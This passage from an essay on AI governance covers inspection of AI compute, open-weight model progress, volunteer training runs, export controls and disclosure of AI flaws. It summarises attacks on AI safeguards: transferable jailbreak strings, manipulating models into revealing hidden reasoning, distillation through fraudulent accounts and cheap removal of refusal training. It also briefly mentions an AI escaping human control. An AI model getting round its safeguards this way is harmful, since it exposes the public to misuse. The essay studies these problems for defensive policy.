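
In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The inspections were meant to detect underground explosions, which seismologists couldn't always distinguish from earthquakes, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

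Daley argues that AI inspections could expose secrets, because one data centre may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector measuring one training run could learn how a company organises its most valuable work, or how quickly a country could direct its chips to a war effort.

Besides its models and training methods, China wants to keep its chip shortages confidential, because an inspector's report on them would help Washington work out which export controls were most effective.

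Americans worry about theft and sabotage. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. A Chinese inspector might notice which component to attack. If the United States and China also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, either country could use a list of verified sites to choose targets.

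Better monitoring technology can make these fears worse. An AI system that detects a forbidden run in power data may also infer from the same data when a company will finish its next model. Daley expects the inspected country to respond by sharing less. Inspectors would then be less certain that it was complying, and opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

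The acceptable level of doubt about compliance depends on what a successful cheat would gain, so experts can't specify it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, honest cooperation is worth 4, undetected cheating 5 and an open race 3. If detection immediately leads to an open race, a 50% chance of detection removes the benefit of cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 20 because it brought a permanent lead, that chance would have to be 94%. People can therefore reasonably demand near-certainty if they expect such a lead, but should accept much less if they expect an advantage of only a few months.

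### Can neutral inspectors and sealed devices help?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in countries that distrust one another. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's tools could be models for AI. But a neutral inspector learns the same secrets as a hostile one, and an intelligence agency can bribe or hack either. The IAEA also doesn't police the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals, so its record is weak evidence that either country would open its most sensitive AI sites.

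The United States and China might not agree on who is neutral. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that they disagree about the role of bodies such as the United Nations. Neutral inspectors would be most useful for counting chips and checking seals, where they need to see very little.

Jointly built devices would better address fears about rigged equipment. Engineers from both countries could design a simple recorder, supervise its production in an older type of chip factory, and take apart randomly chosen copies to look for hidden components. American and Soviet scientists worked together on sensitive measurements in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This helped their governments agree on how to verify limits on the size of tests. But joint production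 doesn't determine who may see an AI recorder's data, and inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody bypassed the recorder.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries help to build and guard. One country would supply encrypted data and the other secret tests, and only the results would come out. An inspector might learn, without seeing the model, that a training run complied with the rules. This would remove much of the reason to fear inspections, provided nobody broke into the data centre, which would be a very attractive target because it would hold both countries' secrets.

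Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if inspectors choose their questions freely. Twenty such answers are enough to identify one possibility among a million. Inspectors who kept asking whether a run was larger than some new figure would soon know its size. Fixing the questions in advance would limit what they could learn. Daley cites research that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but says this research does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

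If equipment faults make honest developers fail 1% of checks, 1,000 checks a year would produce about ten false accusations. To investigate them, someone might have to examine the data that the system was designed to hide. The parties could agree to repeat a failed check first and, if it fails again, let a small joint panel see only the disputed part of the data.

All these safeguards apply to chips that inspectors already know about. A country could prove what its declared chips did without revealing its models, but it can't use the same technique to prove that it has no others. Proving that would require letting inspectors search places where it says there are no chips, including some it wants to keep secret for other reasons.

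## Can independent developers and hackers be included?

A system for finding 10,000 hidden chips won't detect someone with one graphics card and a downloaded model. That person isn't party to treaties or company agreements, and nobody can take the model back. Some of these people are criminals, but many others would gladly help make AI safer if the rules didn't treat them as criminals too.

### What individuals can do in late 2026

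Anyone can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by looking up when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they can see.

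The largest open models need more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent chips to run them. But according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models in most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of 6 to 7 months for the later GLM-5.3, so the gap may not be closing steadily. In one AISI test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with a leading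 closed model until step 11 and then stalled. Each attempt cost about $46.

People can also copy abilities from a closed model by training another model on its answers. The largest known campaigns came from companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account, which is no more than a heavy user might have. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes users who, without breaking into any computer, manipulated its models into revealing their hidden reasoning, and a hobbyist could do the same on a smaller scale.

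Training a new model from scratch is harder, but individuals can now train small ones, and groups can pool their computers over the internet. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes training a 3.8-billion-parameter model alone, in the evenings. *Agora* (2026) covers Pluralis-8B, which was trained in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. The largest completed run over the internet is the one reported in March in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Participants exchanged updates only occasionally, as in the DiLoCo method, and compressed them to less than a hundredth of their normal size. Anyone with suitable chips could join, because software scored each update and left out the unhelpful ones.

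Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that Marin, an open research project, finished the main training of a much larger model on 5 November. The training depended on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The table estimates compute as six operations per active parameter for each word or piece of a word in the training data.

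| Model | Computers | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Vergnes's 3.8B model | Eight rented chips, for $998 | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants, each with at least eight data-centre chips | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Marin 535B | Donated computing | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The MIRI draft would have required American and Chinese inspectors to approve Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B, and would have made Marin's run illegal. None of these models is near the frontier. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to a standard model from 2023 or 2024. Even when "anyone can join" a run, a participant needs eight chips that cost about $50 an hour to rent, as Cruz points out in *Orion-100B*. Cruz's company split a 100-billion-parameter model across 48 individual chips that cost $1.25 an hour each,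 but stopped after two days to save money. At the speed the run reached, those chips would have needed about three and a half years to process a trillion words or pieces of words.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips this decade. Volunteers could break a strict treaty much sooner. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. A network that trained a model at that speed would pass the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in five days.

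### Which dangers are within reach?

Some harms require a fixed level of AI ability, while others require being ahead of everyone else. Individuals become able to cause more harms of the first kind over time because any given ability gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 80% to 90% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adjusts for more features of each model and finds a slower fall of 71% a year.

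Training is also getting cheaper. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) adds that a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in just under five years. Meanwhile, the cost of a frontier model has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

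An individual can already use an open model for fraud, abusive images and attacks on poorly protected computers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had created working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Making a biological weapon is harder because a model's advice doesn't supply materials or laboratory skill. A small trained group is therefore a greater danger than a lone beginner. Building the first AI that permanently escapes human control would probably still take a large company or a state, but individuals could run it too if its developer published the model or thieves stole it.

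### Export controls written without hackers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its 41 members added controls related to "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that the Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance technology. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who later advised the US government, called the intent of the controls "noble" in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*.

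The negotiators tried to protect research by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled and controlling only the products that create, deliver or command it, and the technology for developing it. But to prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to write a program that exploits it, using much the same tools and knowledge as a spyware company. Just Security warned early on that governments would struggle to write rules that covered spyware such as FinFisher without also covering information about flaws and automatic software updates.

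The American draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015), confirmed these fears. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. SC Media explained that an American who found a flaw in a foreign company's software would need a licence before telling the company. Even discussing the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office could require one. Learn Export Compliance describes "a deluge of public comments", many of them warning that the rule would discourage honest research worldwide. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the controls.

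The US government abandoned the draft and renegotiated the international text, this time with Moussouris and another security expert advising it. In December 2017 the members, now 42, exempted people who disclose flaws or respond to cyberattacks. CyberScoop reported that officials, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the change. The United States put its revised controls into force in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

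The controls also did little to stop some of the spyware companies they targeted. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and did not revoke it until 2016. A law against tools that remove an AI model's safeguards could likewise hinder honest testers more than criminals.

### How hackers and software makers learned to cooperate

In the 1990s many software makers ignored reports of flaws. Some hackers responded by publishing every detail at once, which pushed companies to make repairs but also showed criminals how to attack. Companies sometimes went to court, as did Boston's transport authority, which in 2008 obtained an order stopping three students from giving a talk about flaws in its fare cards. The conference had already handed out their slides.

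Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gradually replaced much of this conflict. It usually works like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh can step in.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The maker prepares a repair, and the two sides agree on a publication date.
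4. The maker releases the repair with a public warning. A shared catalogue gives the flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it.
5. The finder publishes the details and gets the credit.

Deadlines keep this from being used to hide flaws. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a repair exists. Google's Project Zero team gives the maker 90 days to release a repair, and if it arrives in time, gives users another 30 to install it. If criminals are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

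Many organisations now pay hackers who report security flaws. In 2016 the Pentagon invited hackers to attack some of its public websites, received 138 valid reports and paid about $75,000 for them. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer crime law, though private parties can still sue them.

This system meets the participation constraint far better than the Wassenaar controls did. Finders get recognition, money and some legal protection, while makers get time to repair their products. Participants don't have to share the same politics. Either side can also punish bad faith, the finder by publishing and the maker by refusing to pay.

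Governments can still disrupt the reporting of software flaws, since they want secret flaws for spying. A Chinese rule from 2021 requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours and forbids researchers to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. That November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used around the world, and reported it to the American foundation whose volunteers maintained the software. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

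### Reporting flaws in AI

Coordinated disclosure already works for ordinary software flaws in AI products, such as a website that leaks customers' conversations. It needs changes when the flaw is in the model's behaviour. If a tester gets a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, the developer can block that request but may not be able to block a slightly different one, so it is harder to tell when the flaw is fixed.

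Many models can also share the same flaw. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used open models to find strings of text that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. If they had told only one company, the others would have remained exposed. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. Such a centre could also warn developers in rival countries without their governments having to negotiate each time.

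Developers can also suspend the accounts of people who test closed models, and someone testing whether a model will help a poisoner looks very much like a poisoner. In 2024 Longpre and another group of researchers proposed a safe harbour. Developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and would protect their accounts from suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

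Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the proposal suggests letting universities or other independent bodies decide who gets protected access. This is sensible for the most dangerous tests, but it could exclude self-taught hackers who have no employer or don't want to give their names. A developer could let anyone test less dangerous behaviour and judge them by what they report, as ordinary bug bounties do.

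AI bounties have gradually broadened. OpenAI's first programme, in 2023, excluded ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that blocked questions about chemical weapons, and paid $55,000 in total to four people who defeated all eight levels. But AI has made false reports easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI. Bounties for AI flaws will need quick automatic checks, or small deposits that honest reporters get back.

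Open-weight models are the hardest case because their publisher can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. If a tester finds that such a model gives dangerous help, a public report may benefit criminals more than users. The tester can still warn those who could block resulting attacks, such as software makers or public health agencies, and tell the publisher what to change in its next model.

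### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic applied the idea of advance warning to a whole model. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, so through Project Glasswing it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to help them secure their software. Two months later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

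The value of such a head start depends on how soon attackers get a similar model. If defenders repair 20% of the remaining serious flaws each month, about half are left after three months and about a quarter after six. How far open models lag behind therefore matters to every hospital and bank, including those that never use AI. Defenders also need to get repairs to users faster, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its published repair, as the Firefox experiment showed.

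Independent hackers had little part in Project Glasswing, because one company chose who could join. Careful selection was reasonable for such a dangerous tool, but it left out many people who find flaws and many small organisations that need help. Some defenders turned to open models instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against OpenAI's agents in July. A future programme could reserve places for volunteer maintainers and hackers with a record of reporting flaws responsibly, and let an outside panel choose them.

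### Criminals and models that nobody can recall

Bounties won't persuade someone who can earn more from ransom. Police can arrest some criminals, but the rest still depend on companies that publish models, rent out computers or sell chips. Governments can regulate those companies.

Publishers are the best place to start because there are far fewer of them than users. A government could require them to test powerful models before release, including versions with the safeguards removed, since a criminal would remove them too. It could also require them to delay the release so that defenders can prepare. But the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If 12 publishers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so would be 46%.

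American rules alone would achieve little, so a duty to test would have to cover Chinese publishers too. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two American models released or announced that week, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western ones. The US government isn't close to imposing such a duty even at home. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open models, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated banning them and decided against it.

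The European Union regulates the most powerful open models. But under its 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. The threshold spares hobbyists from rules meant for large companies, so governments would do better to punish harmful use than to lower the threshold for everyone.

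Cloud providers can check who their customers are and report large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer could split a run among several providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split deposits. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) says Chinese AI companies have already used a similar method to copy American models, spreading their requests across many services to avoid detection. Providers could catch more of this by comparing records, though they would have to share information about honest customers too. A reporting threshold for training won't catch someone who rents one chip to run a finished model, but providers can cut that person off when victims complain, as web hosts already do with fraudulent sites.

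Chip sellers can record large orders. Each Covenant-72B participant needed eight data-centre chips, which together have about as much computing power as 18 H100s, just enough to require registration under the MIRI draft. Most Pluralis-8B contributors used ordinary graphics cards, which millions of people buy for games. Registering all those cards would invade many people's privacy and catch few criminals.

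Some of the most useful duties concern physical materials rather than computers. Someone trying to make a virus may have to order DNA, and a supplier can refuse a suspicious order regardless of which AI model the buyer used.

### Safeguards that resist removal

Duties on publishers would be less burdensome if publishers could build safeguards that survived tampering. Most open models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in their training, and a little further training can undo this. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

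A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. For the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a small model's data. The model still lacked this knowledge after they retrained it on 300 million words and word fragments about the subject, and the filtering had little effect on its performance on unrelated tasks. But the model could still use dangerous information included in a question. The method is also less suitable for hacking, because a model trained without material on software flaws would write poor code.

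A temporary safeguard can still be useful. If it cost $1 million to defeat, most individuals couldn't afford to try. But if that cost fell as fast as the cost of training, it would drop to about $1,000 in just under five years. Even before then, someone who could pay might publish the altered model for anyone to download.
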